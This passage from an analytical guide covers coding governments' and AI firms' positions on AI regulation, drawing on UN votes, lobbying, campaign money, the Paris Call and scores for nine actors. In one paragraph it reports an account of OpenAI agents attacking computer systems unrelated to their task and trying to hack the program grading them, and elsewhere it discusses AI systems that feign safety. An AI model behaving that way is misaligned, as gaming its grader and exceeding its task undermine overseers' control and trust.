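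Consensus is the hardest result to interpret, because letting a text pass shows only that a government did not think it worth opposing that day, not that it agreed. The General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue without a vote in August 2025, and the EU said it was pleased by the consensus. The United States could have demanded a vote but did not. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that, the same morning, the United States demanded a recorded vote on cooperation between the UN and a group of former Soviet states, then cast the only vote against it. Within a month the United States was attacking global governance of AI, and in February 2026 it voted against the panel's members.

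### Existing datasets and coding by language models

Researchers can sometimes use existing collections such as AGORA, an archive from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It contains AI laws, regulations, standards and similar documents, with summaries and tags for the risks they address and the methods they use. Its early coverage was mainly American. It collects rules rather than speeches, so it is better for finding out what a government requires at home than what it would accept from abroad.

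Language models can now do much of the reading. In 2023, Fabrizio Gilardi, Meysam Alizadeh and Maël Kubli found that ChatGPT classified tweets and news articles more accurately than paid online workers, by about 25 percentage points on average, for less than a third of a cent each. Today's models are far more capable. But accuracy on other material doesn't guarantee accuracy on diplomatic texts, which are harder than tweets in one respect, because much of their meaning lies in what a delegation avoids saying.

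Even a very accurate model can give misleading results for a rare item. Suppose that 40 speeches out of 1,000 ask for binding limits on frontier AI, and that the model classifies 95% of each group correctly. It flags 38 of the 40 but also 48 of the other 960, so more than half of the 86 flagged speeches are errors. A person should read every flagged speech, and also a random sample of the rest to estimate how many the model missed.

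A model has also learned a great deal about governments in training, so it may code an ambiguous American speech from what it learned about American policy instead of from the text. Coders can test for this by removing the names of countries and speakers and running the texts again. If many codes change, the model was relying on its background knowledge. Coders can also have the model quote the passage that supports each code, then use a simple program to confirm that the quotation appears in the text.

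Running the same model twice can't replace a second coder, because the two runs will tend to repeat the same errors. A high alpha between them shows only that the model is consistent. A better test is to have two people code a random sample by hand, settle their disagreements and compare the model's codes with the agreed ones. Naoki Egami and colleagues showed in 2023 how to use such a sample to correct later statistical analyses for the model's errors. Without a correction, even a small error rate can bias the results if the model makes more mistakes about some countries than others. Coders should also record the model's version and the exact instructions, since a later version may code the same speech differently.

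### The Second Committee vote of November 2026

Correct voting records can still produce wrong scores, as a recent vote on AI shows. In November 2026, Russia introduced a draft resolution in the Second Committee that affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian uses of AI in development, and that also dealt with support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites a UN press release.

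The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Зампостпреда при ООН: Россия добилась принятия резолюции по ИИ* (2026), reported the same totals for and against but only 42 abstentions. The press release's figure is more likely to be right, because Kommersant published within hours of the vote. Coders should still take each state's vote from the official record and check it for corrections. After a Second Committee vote in 2025, for example, Micronesia, Nepal and Serbia told the UN that they had meant to vote in favour.

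The reasons delegations gave for their votes, and what they had said in February about the scientific panel, don't justify coding "yes" as support for UN governance of AI and "no" as opposition. That coding would group the EU and Canada with the United States as opponents, and would make Russia and its co-sponsors (Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua) the leading supporters.

| Government | UN scientific panel, February 2026 | Russian draft, November 2026 | Reason given in November |
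|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voted against | Opposed | It favoured particular technologies and approaches |
| European Union | Welcomed it | Opposed | It departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence another UN process before talks on the substance |
| Canada and Australia | Welcomed it | Opposed | Mainly procedural |
| Paraguay | Voted against | Opposed | None found |
| Mexico | Welcomed it | Supported | It asked for respect for the mandates of the panel and the Dialogue |
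| Zambia | No statement found | Abstained | Poorer countries had no secured funding to take part in the next Dialogue |

The February vote appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 to 2, with two abstentions. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, so at least 55 of the 57 states that opposed the Russian draft had not voted against the panel nine months earlier. It is very unlikely that so many governments turned against the UN's work on AI in between.

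The American "no" in February was a vote against UN governance of AI. Newsday (2026) quotes the diplomat Lauren Lovelace: "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also complained about how the UN chose the panel, but her main objection would apply to any panel.

Ukraine abstained in February even though its representative supported the panel. He objected to the Russian expert on it, who he said had close links to Russian state institutions. Scoring abstentions as half-hearted support would misclassify both Ukraine's vote and Zambia's abstention in November, since Zambia seems to have wanted more from the UN process.

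Explanations of vote can mislead as well. In November, the American objection about particular technologies sounded as technical as Canada's. Someone who read only the November statements would put the two governments together again, which is why coders should compare several votes by the same state. The format also limits what delegations can say. The United Nations transcript of a Second Committee meeting records that explanations may last no more than three minutes, and that a draft's sponsors may not explain their votes at all. A coder has to look for Russia's reasons in its speech introducing the draft or in what its diplomats told the press. (The UN makes these transcripts by speech recognition and doesn't treat them as official records, so important quotations need checking.)

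Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, thinks the procedural objections were an excuse. According to Kommersant, he accused Western states of using tricks to put off important decisions, and said that the draft's supporters wanted a digital future free from the dictates of certain countries and corporations. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, gives a similar account. Chumakov has an obvious interest in this explanation, but states can use procedural objections to avoid saying that they don't want Russia to take the lead. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the draft came before the discussions it was meant to influence. If a similar text is put to a vote after those discussions and the EU still opposes it, Chumakov's explanation will be more plausible, especially if another country sponsors the text.

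The human rights item separates national strategies well, but it could rank governments absurdly if applied to the draft. One of the draft's clauses requires respect for human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. A coder who used Faveri and Bhasin's 1 or 0 would give a 1 to North Korea, a co-sponsor, and might mark Canada and Norway down for their votes.

None of these votes was about binding limits on frontier AI. Lovelace's statement is fairly good evidence for scoring the United States 0 on such limits, with medium confidence because she was rejecting UN authority in general. Russia's draft fits a 1, since it asks for cooperation but no legal restrictions. Voting against the draft should not change the EU's score. The General Assembly's plenary was due to consider the draft in December. Any vote there should get its own entry, because states that missed the committee vote can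 take part and others can change their votes.

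## Comparing what firms and governments say with what they do

The scores so far are based mostly on statements, such as essays, speeches, strategies and votes on non-binding texts. An actor's stated position is what it says it supports, and its revealed position is what its votes, lobbying, spending and conduct suggest it supports. A coder who combines the two in one score can't distinguish a company that wants rules from one that only says it does.

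### Ranking evidence by what it costs

The economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that a signal separates sincere people from pretenders only if pretenders would lose more by sending it than they would gain from being believed. The table uses this principle to rank six kinds of evidence, from those that require the least sacrifice to those that require the most.

| Evidence | Cost of faking it | How it can mislead |
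|---|---|---|
| Speech or essay | Almost none | The real audience may be staff, investors or voters |
| Signature | Small, unless the text has deadlines or penalties | Signatories can read vague terms differently |
| Reply to a government consultation | Small, but the requests are specific and public | Actors often ask for more than they expect to get |
| Lobbying on a named bill | Moderate, because the bill may pass | A trade association may lobby the other way for the same company |
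| Money | Depends on the donor's wealth | It can buy goodwill as well as policy |
| Compliance when it hurts | High, in lost sales, contracts or time | The actor may have a commercial reason too |

Money ranks high on the list, but the sums are small for the largest companies. Anthropic has given $40 million to an advocacy group, about 0.004% of the company's value, which Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts at close to $1 trillion. That is equivalent to $4 for someone with $100,000.

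Suppose that a coder thinks a firm is equally likely to be sincere or insincere about wanting rules, that 95% of sincere firms and 80% of insincere ones would give a speech asking for them, and that 50% and 5% would delay a profitable product for safety. (The figures are invented.) The chance that the firm is sincere is then

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54% after a speech

0.50 / (0.50 + 0.05) ≈ 91% after a delay

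The speech barely changes the estimated probability that the firm is sincere. Refusing to give the speech lowers it to 20%, while failing to delay the product lowers it only to about 34%, since half of the sincere firms wouldn't delay either.

### Two scores for one question

Coders have to score stated and revealed positions on the same question. Nearly all of the lobbying and campaign money concerns American domestic law, so coders need a second scale for domestic legal duties on frontier developers.

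| Score | What earns it |
|---|---|
| 0 | Opposes any new legal duties |
| 1 | Prefers voluntary commitments, or a light national law that overrides stricter ones |
| 2 | Supports duties to disclose safety plans and incidents |
| 3 | Supports compulsory independent testing, with penalties |
| 4 | Supports a government power to block training or release |

An actor's stated score is based on what it says it wants. Its revealed score is the strictest duty it has backed with lobbying, money or conduct that required a sacrifice. If its actions conflict, recent ones and those that required more sacrifice count for more.

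Coders should report both scores, for example "4 stated, 2 revealed", with the date of each, instead of subtracting one from the other. The scores can differ because the actor changed its mind between the two dates. Coders should also record whether the actor has had a chance to act on its stated position. A firm's position is untested if it says it supports a power to block dangerous models but has never had to take a position on a bill containing one.

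### Campaign money in 2026

Super PACs are American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Two days after the 2026 elections, those focused on AI had spent a total of $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Reports covering the period up to 23 November were due at the Federal Election Commission on 3 December, and are the better source for coders who need final figures.

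In an earlier count using Transformer's two labels, Fortune (2026) reported that "pro-innovation" groups had spent $22 million by late June and "pro-safety" groups nearly $28 million. The labels are convenient for adding up spending but show little about what each donor wants.

The candidates that Leading the Future, the main pro-innovation network, has helped are a misleading guide to its aims. The network wants one national law that overrides the states. But Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that it spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. It also spent $8.2 million in a Democratic primary against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law. The winner, Micah Lasher, has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

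Its later spending is even harder to interpret. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Helping a candidate who is going to win anyway mostly buys goodwill. Donors and payments are also hard to trace. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and a watchdog alleges that this breaks disclosure rules.

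The pro-safety side is just as mixed. Public First Action, a non-profit tied to three super PACs, had raised more than $80 million by 30 June (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). Anthropic gave $20 million of that, so about three-quarters came from other donors. The pro-safety label also covers Guardrails Alliance, which opposes AI companies' money in politics.

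Executives' donations need separate entries from those of their firms.

| Donor | Donation | Can it pay for election campaigns? |
|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million to Leading the Future | Yes |
| OpenAI | None, by its own account | |
| Dario Amodei | $1 million to Public First | Yes |
| Anthropic | $40 million to Public First Action | No, under Anthropic's terms |
| Meta | $65 million planned for state races | Yes |

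Many accounts merge these entries. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs "backed by OpenAI", and *Bleeding the Future*, by the boycott campaign QuitGPT, attributes Leading the Future to "ChatGPT & Palantir". Campaign Legal Center's total of more than $180 million combines gifts from companies, executives and investors.

Treating OpenAI and Leading the Future as completely separate would be the opposite mistake. Hashim and Irwin report that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, helped found the group. Because Lehane runs the company's policy work, his role is better evidence about OpenAI than Brockman's donation is. It still belongs in a low-confidence note, because OpenAI says that no such group speaks for it.

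Anthropic's restriction on its donations also matters less than it seems. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* notes that people had widely expected the first gift to pay for political advertisements. But if Public First Action was going to spend $20 million on public education anyway, the gift freed $20 million from other donors for the group's other work, including elections.

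### OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI has long called for AI regulation in general while resisting particular rules. In May 2023, Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that could grant and revoke licences for powerful models. A month later, *Time* published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to keep general-purpose models like its own out of the strictest category of the AI Act. In August 2024, it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing and outside audits, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. In March 2025, it asked for relief from state AI laws in its reply to a White House consultation.

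After its reversal on AI liability in Illinois in spring 2026, a coder could move its revealed score from 1 to 2.

The heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026 (Euronews, *Les géants de l'IA appellent à freiner par crainte d'une dérive*, 2026). OpenAI and its leaders have since taken three steps, none of which required much of the company. Brockman dropped his second gift to Leading the Future, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, 2026). Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In November, OpenAI signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety.

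**Anthropic** has the most demanding stated position. In July 2026, it wrote that governments should be able to verify companies' safety claims, fine them and "slow or block the deployment" of models that could cause catastrophe (Anthropic (2026)), so its stated score is 4. It has lobbied for less. In 2024, it asked California to drop a provision of SB 1047 that would have let the state sue before any harm had occurred, and then said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025, it endorsed a successor bill, SB 53, which later passed and mainly requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Its revealed score is therefore 2.

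Anthropic also has the clearest examples of costly conduct, though they suggest different stances. It lost government business by refusing to drop two restrictions on military use of Claude. It gave up sales by releasing Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find thousands of serious software flaws, only to selected cyber defenders. But in February 2026, it abandoned a 2023 promise not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also signed the Paris Call after the September call, but this is much weaker evidence than any of these three decisions.

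**Meta** has asked for the least regulation. In July 2025, it refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it. Meta also did not sign the Paris Call. It called SB 53 a positive step, but this is weak evidence of support because California had already adopted the law. A month earlier, Meta had announced a super PAC to support California candidates who favour light regulation of AI. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million on state races. Federal filings miss most spending of this kind, so a coder who used only those would badly underestimate Meta's political activity.

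| Firm | Stated | Revealed | Main reason for the revealed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 (November 2026) | 2 (spring 2026) | Endorsed a stricter Illinois bill after years of resisting similar ones |
| Anthropic | 4 (July 2026) | 2 (September 2025) | Backed disclosure laws, with its support for blocking powers untested |
| Meta | 2 (September 2025) | 1 (February 2026) | Planned to fund candidates who favour light regulation |

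OpenAI's stated score of 3 comes from the Paris Call's language on independent evaluation, and Meta's stated score of 2 relies on one remark, so both deserve low confidence. The gaps between what firms say and what they do don't rank the firms by support for regulation, because a company that openly opposed every rule would have no gap.

The most useful missing evidence is what each firm did with its models after the September call. A coder should look for cases where a firm postponed a training run, held back a release after a bad test result, or followed an outside evaluator's advice to its own disadvantage.

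### What the Paris Call shows

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, clearer responsibility for harm, and faster sharing of information about serious incidents.

The wording of commitments varies in strength. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) commits developers, without exceptions, to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training. But developers need only support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. The signatories also promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which adds nothing in a country without such standards.

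The declaration contains no deadlines. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, said the declaration lacked teeth, and that it sets no shared limits on risk. A signatory that has built no shutdown mechanism by 2028 could still say it is working on one. By contrast, the companies that signed the Frontier Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. Meta published its framework a week before the summit, while several other signatories missed the date. Once the deadline passed, the signatures became informative because anyone could check which companies had kept the promise.

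A signature on the Paris Call fits a score of 1 for support for binding limits, because the text calls for common standards and cooperation but no international legal restrictions. Refusing to sign could be more informative, because the text demands so little. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. But the list of signatories was still open, and a government or firm could be missing because it opposed the text, had not finished its legal review or was not invited. Coders should look for a stated reason before lowering anyone's score.

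Coders should also save the exact version of the text. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies. The Dutch government's list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out the company Sakana AI. The Canadian text calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch text and the host's version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), add "verification" to those areas. A coder who cited the declaration as evidence that Canada wants verification would be relying on a word that is not in the Canadian version.

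Britain plans to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026), so outsiders will be able to check whether it does.

### The United States and France

The United States rejects global governance of AI but makes many arrangements with other countries. In December 2025, it launched Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on securing supply chains for chips, minerals and AI infrastructure, with partners including Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Britain. India joined in February 2026. In July 2026, American and British government testers jointly examined the Chinese model Kimi K3, and in September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China.

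These arrangements are consistent with the American rejection of "global governance". American officials have objected to giving authority to the UN or another central body, not to all cooperation, and none of the arrangements gives such a body authority. On binding limits, the United States scores 0 for both its stated and revealed positions. The arrangements are better evidence of its position on locus of control, because they suggest that Washington prefers working with allies. An agreement that let foreign inspectors into American laboratories would depart from its stated position.

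The US government's actions on domestic rules differ more from its statements. In June 2026, it banned foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, a much stricter measure than President Trump's praise of light regulation had suggested.

France has the opposite record. It hosted and signed the Paris Call, which endorsed compliance with rigorous standards under official oversight and independent evaluation. That fits a stated 3 on the domestic scale. But in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy had tried to replace the AI Act's planned obligations for the most general models with codes of conduct, which fits a 1. France accepted the final law, including obligations for these models, in 2024. In November 2025, it joined Germany in asking to delay the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, by a year. The European Commission then proposed delaying those rules by up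 to sixteen months.

The request for a delay is weak evidence about frontier AI, because the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. Europe is also adding obligations while it postpones others, including strict product liability rules that start on 9 December 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). The 2023 episode is more relevant but three years old, so France's entry should read "3 stated (2026), 1 revealed (2023)", with low confidence and a note that its position may have changed.

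It is harder to explain why France did not sign an appeal of 21 September 2026, in which leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of advanced AI (Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*). Seven weeks later, the Paris Call credited a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" with helping to lay the groundwork for cooperation. If that is the same appeal, as seems likely, France hosted a declaration that praised a text it had declined to join. How firmly France supports enforcing the AI Act against frontier developers, including the French company Mistral, would be a better guide to its position than whether it signed either text.

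### Hypocrisy and regulatory capture

A company can sincerely ask governments to slow AI down while building it as fast as it can. Suppose two firms each value racing while the other slows down at 4, both slowing down at 3, both racing at 2, and slowing down alone at 1. Each firm gets one point more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2. A rule that bound both would give each of them 3, so a firm with these preferences would campaign for the rule and race until it passed.

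David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar and still an adviser to Trump, has a less charitable explanation. In October 2025, he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit, for instance by supporting rules that established companies can afford and newcomers cannot. If compliance cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 20%.

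In September 2026, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that they should slow down without asking for anything in return. In *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, Bolt (2026) presents this as a test of the companies' sincerity, since they don't need Washington's permission to slow down. Sacks also thinks the danger is exaggerated and told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

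His test is fair to a firm that could give up some of its lead without falling behind, but not to one whose rivals would overtake it within weeks, because that firm's restraint would do little for safety. Companies may also need the government's help to slow down together, since an agreement between competitors to delay products could break antitrust law.

A firm seeking regulatory capture would also race while it lobbied, so racing doesn't show which explanation is correct. Coders need evidence that one explanation predicts and the other doesn't.

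| Evidence | If the firm is sincere | If it seeks capture |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Accepts duties that fall mainly on the most capable models, including its own | Prefers fixed costs that small rivals can't afford |
| Place in the race | Supports the same limits whether it is ahead or behind | Supports limits when they would protect its lead |
| Who decides | Accepts a regulator independent of the industry | Wants its own staff or standards to shape enforcement |
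| Liability | Accepts it alongside other rules | Wants compliance to protect it from lawsuits |
| Acting alone | Takes precautions that cost it little | Waits for a law |

The evidence is mixed on whether AI companies support regulation sincerely or to capture it for their own benefit. Replying to Sacks in October 2025, Amodei pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue under $500 million, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to crush start-ups. But Anthropic's main competitors are too large for the exemption, and the chip controls it supports would hold back Chinese rivals. OpenAI's earlier support for a liability shield in Illinois fits capture better than sincerity. Its later reversal is some evidence of sincerity, although pressure from staff and the public may explain it.

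People can support the same law out of moral conviction or self-interest. In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists and bootleggers had both benefited from bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans removed their legal competition. Similarly, a company can employ some people who support a bill because they fear catastrophe and others who support it because they see a commercial advantage.

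Evidence of regulatory capture wouldn't show that AI needs no rules. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is wrong to call regulation unnecessary but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Someone who agrees with Noah could support a strict law but want the companies' lobbyists kept out of the drafting.

Sacks wants product liability, rather than government approvals, to discipline AI companies, and firms' responses to that proposal would be a good test of their motives. Liability requires no licence, so it gives established firms less protection against newcomers, and a firm seeking regulatory capture would have little reason to support it. A firm that feared catastrophe should support strict liability at least as a second-best measure, though it could reasonably object that no company could pay for a disaster that killed millions. If Anthropic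 or OpenAI lobbied against a strict liability bill while still asking for licences, Sacks's explanation would become more convincing.

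## Placing nine actors and finding where the single spectrum fails

One way to test the single spectrum is to score several actors with the same anchors and check whether they rank in the same order on fear of AI as on support for binding limits. The nine actors below are MIRI, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Dario Amodei, Marc Andreessen, Vitalik Buterin, Steve Bannon, the Chinese government, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, counted as one actor because they write together. DAIR and the Narayanan-Kapoor pair both doubt that AI will cause extinction, but they want different things from governments.

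### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out their position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they class it with electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually as people learned to use them. They reject the idea that AI will soon become a superintelligence beyond human control.

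Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could find out whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. By contrast, no measurement today could settle whether there will be a nuclear war in the next decade.

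Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts come mainly from how organisations adopt technology. A robot told to fetch paperclips might steal them if it took the order too literally, but its owners would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important. An AI that only pretended to be safe would be harder to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this an engineering problem, since developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception.

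Both sides can cite an incident from 2026. In Amodei's account, a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal, as one would expect if failures appear while the stakes are low. But the agents came from a leading developer, and Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on organisations waiting for good test results before they give AI more responsibility, and competitive pressure is a reason not to wait.

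They oppose "nonproliferation", meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models. They think governments could not enforce these limits, because the necessary knowledge is widespread and costs keep falling. They also argue that the limits would leave a few companies in control, so a single flaw or leak could do enormous damage.

They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm wherever it comes from. Some of their measures, such as early warning systems, whistleblower protections and more international cooperation, would help no matter how AI develops. Others, such as open models and having several regulators instead of one, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing the second group cautiously and being ready to change course.

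Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. A policy that protects against one future can increase the danger in the other.

In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson challenged them in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, which asks whether AI is normal. He agrees with them that AI will affect jobs slowly but thinks its dangers justify extraordinary government action. Their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, gives three signs that an intervention is extraordinary: it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens toolmakers instead of those who misuse the tools, and bypasses normal lawmaking.

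They don't reject every control. They call American export controls on chips "modest" and consider voluntary testing before release one of the milder interventions. They also admit that the US government has done little to build resilience, which is a serious weakness in their plan because it needs legislators, agencies, hospitals and power companies all to act.

Their strongest objection to a treaty is that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, the scarce material that makes nuclear weapons easier to control. MIRI thinks specialised chips can play that role, because frontier training needs thousands of them. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, a project that needs 1,000 chips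 today would need about

1,000 / 3⁵ ≈ 4

Both sides therefore agree that controls on chips alone would become less effective. MIRI would also restrict research to stop the improvements, while Narayanan and Kapoor would prepare for capable AI to spread.

### DAIR and the companies

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded DAIR in 2021, a year after she left Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. DAIR studies how AI affects people with little power over it, including the workers who label its training data.

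According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, DAIR's research philosophy includes communities' right to refuse a harmful system even if it works. DAIR does not consider AI inevitable.

When the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in March 2023, Gebru and three co-authors replied on DAIR's website. They dismissed the letter's apocalyptic scenarios as a distraction from harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. They wanted regulation to make companies disclose their training data and to hold them accountable for the results. They wanted to restrain the companies without believing that AI threatened human survival.

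The reply contained no call for international limits on frontier AI, although Gebru has made an argument that could support them. In a 2024 paper, she and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, and that engineers should build systems for well-defined tasks instead. Someone who accepts this could favour a ban on the most general systems without fearing extinction. But the paper belongs in Gebru's own entry, because she did not write it as DAIR's position.

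Oldenburg and Papyshev criticise scholars in this tradition for a fatalism of their own, since some suggest that AI's harms are too deeply embedded for rules to fix. This criticism applies less to DAIR than to some of those scholars, because DAIR demands a right of refusal and would have little reason to do so if it thought refusal was useless.

### Nine profiles

The scores in the table are the author's reading of the evidence, and no second coder has checked them. H, M and L stand for high, medium and low confidence, and a dash means "no position found". "Dispersed" is short for "many dispersed holders".

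| Actor | Risk | Feasibility | Who builds | Who oversees | Openness | Sovereignty | Binding limits | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 4 H | 3 L | Nobody H | International body M | – | – | 4 H | Draft agreement and summary, November 2025 to May 2026 |
| Aschenbrenner | 2 M | 1 M | National government M | National government M | – | – | 0 L | "Situational Awareness", June 2024 |
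| Amodei | 2 M | 2 M | Firms H | National government M | 2 L | – | 2 M | Essays, June to November 2026, and an older risk estimate |
| Andreessen | 0 H | – | Firms H | Nobody H | 3 H | – | 0 M | Two essays, June and October 2023 |
| Buterin | 2 M | 2 L | Dispersed M | Dispersed M | 2 M | – | 3 M | Essays and posts, November 2023 to January 2025 |
| Bannon | 2 L | – | Firms L | National government M | – | 1 L | – | Speech, 2017; letter and event, May and September 2026 |
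| Narayanan and Kapoor | 1 L | 1 M | Dispersed M | Dispersed M | 3 M | – | 0 M | Essays, April 2025 to 2026 |
| DAIR | 0 L | – | Dispersed M | Dispersed L | – | – | – | Research philosophy, 2022; reply to the pause letter, March 2023 |
| Chinese government | 2 L | – | Firms L | National government M | 3 M | 1 M | 1 M | Bletchley Declaration, 2023; speeches, 2025 to 2026; South China Sea ruling, 2016 |

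Four of these entries required difficult judgements.

Aschenbrenner's 0 for binding limits is the most debatable score. He gets a 0 because he wanted to race instead of making a deal before either side had won. His feasibility score of 1 refers to that deal, and the two scores should refer to the same agreement. He would offer China safety rules once democracies had a comfortable lead, which sounds like conditional support and would earn a 3 if the score covered that later offer.

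Amodei's preferred overseer has changed since 2024, when he mainly described a coalition of allies. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes mandatory testing by outside experts for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and would let the government block or reverse a release. Allied countries would coordinate their rules, but each would keep "full authority over its own affairs". The proposal fits a 2 for openness because the tests don't exclude open models. However, a government could not reverse an open release, so in practice it would have to be stricter about approving one.

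Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to estimate the probability of catastrophe, so their score must come from what they say about the danger. In his slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says of the world's preparedness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track". That suggests he thinks a catastrophe is possible but unlikely. They score 0 on binding limits because they explicitly oppose restricting who may build powerful AI, although they welcome international cooperation.

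China's score of 2 for perceived risk is based mostly on its signing the Bletchley Declaration, which mentioned the potential for catastrophic harm. Signing it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders expect.

The sovereignty column is nearly empty because scoring sovereignty requires evidence from outside AI. Governments vote on treaties and obey or defy courts, but a software company's founder rarely has to take a position on the International Criminal Court. The dimension is probably much more useful for governments than for people and firms.

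### Counting pairs

The single spectrum predicts that actors who fear AI more will also support binding limits more. This can be tested by comparing the actors two at a time. For example, MIRI scores higher than Amodei on both perceived risk and support for limits, so that pair fits the prediction. A pair would contradict it if one actor feared AI more but the other supported limits more.

Bannon and DAIR have no score for binding limits, which leaves seven actors and

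(7 × 6) / 2 = 21

pairs.

| Result | Pairs | Which pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same order | 12 | MIRI and each of the other six; Amodei, Buterin and China, each compared with Andreessen and with Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Opposite orders | 0 | None |
| Equal fear, different support | 6 | Every pair among Aschenbrenner, Amodei, Buterin and China |
| Different fear, equal support | 3 | Every pair among Andreessen, Narayanan and Kapoor, and Aschenbrenner |

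Perceived risk and support for limits both rank 12 of the pairs of actors, and in all 12 the actor that perceives more risk also supports limits more. This favors the single spectrum more than its critics might expect.

But fear doesn't correctly predict the other nine pairs. Six of them come from four actors who all score 2 for perceived risk but score 0, 1, 2 and 3 for binding limits. Their risk scores don't distinguish Aschenbrenner, who wanted to race, from Buterin, who would accept a worldwide slowdown as a last resort. In the remaining three pairs, both actors oppose limits equally, but the spectrum still places them apart.

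MIRI also accounts for half of the successes. Without it, fear correctly predicts only 6 of the remaining 15 pairs.

### The worst misplacements

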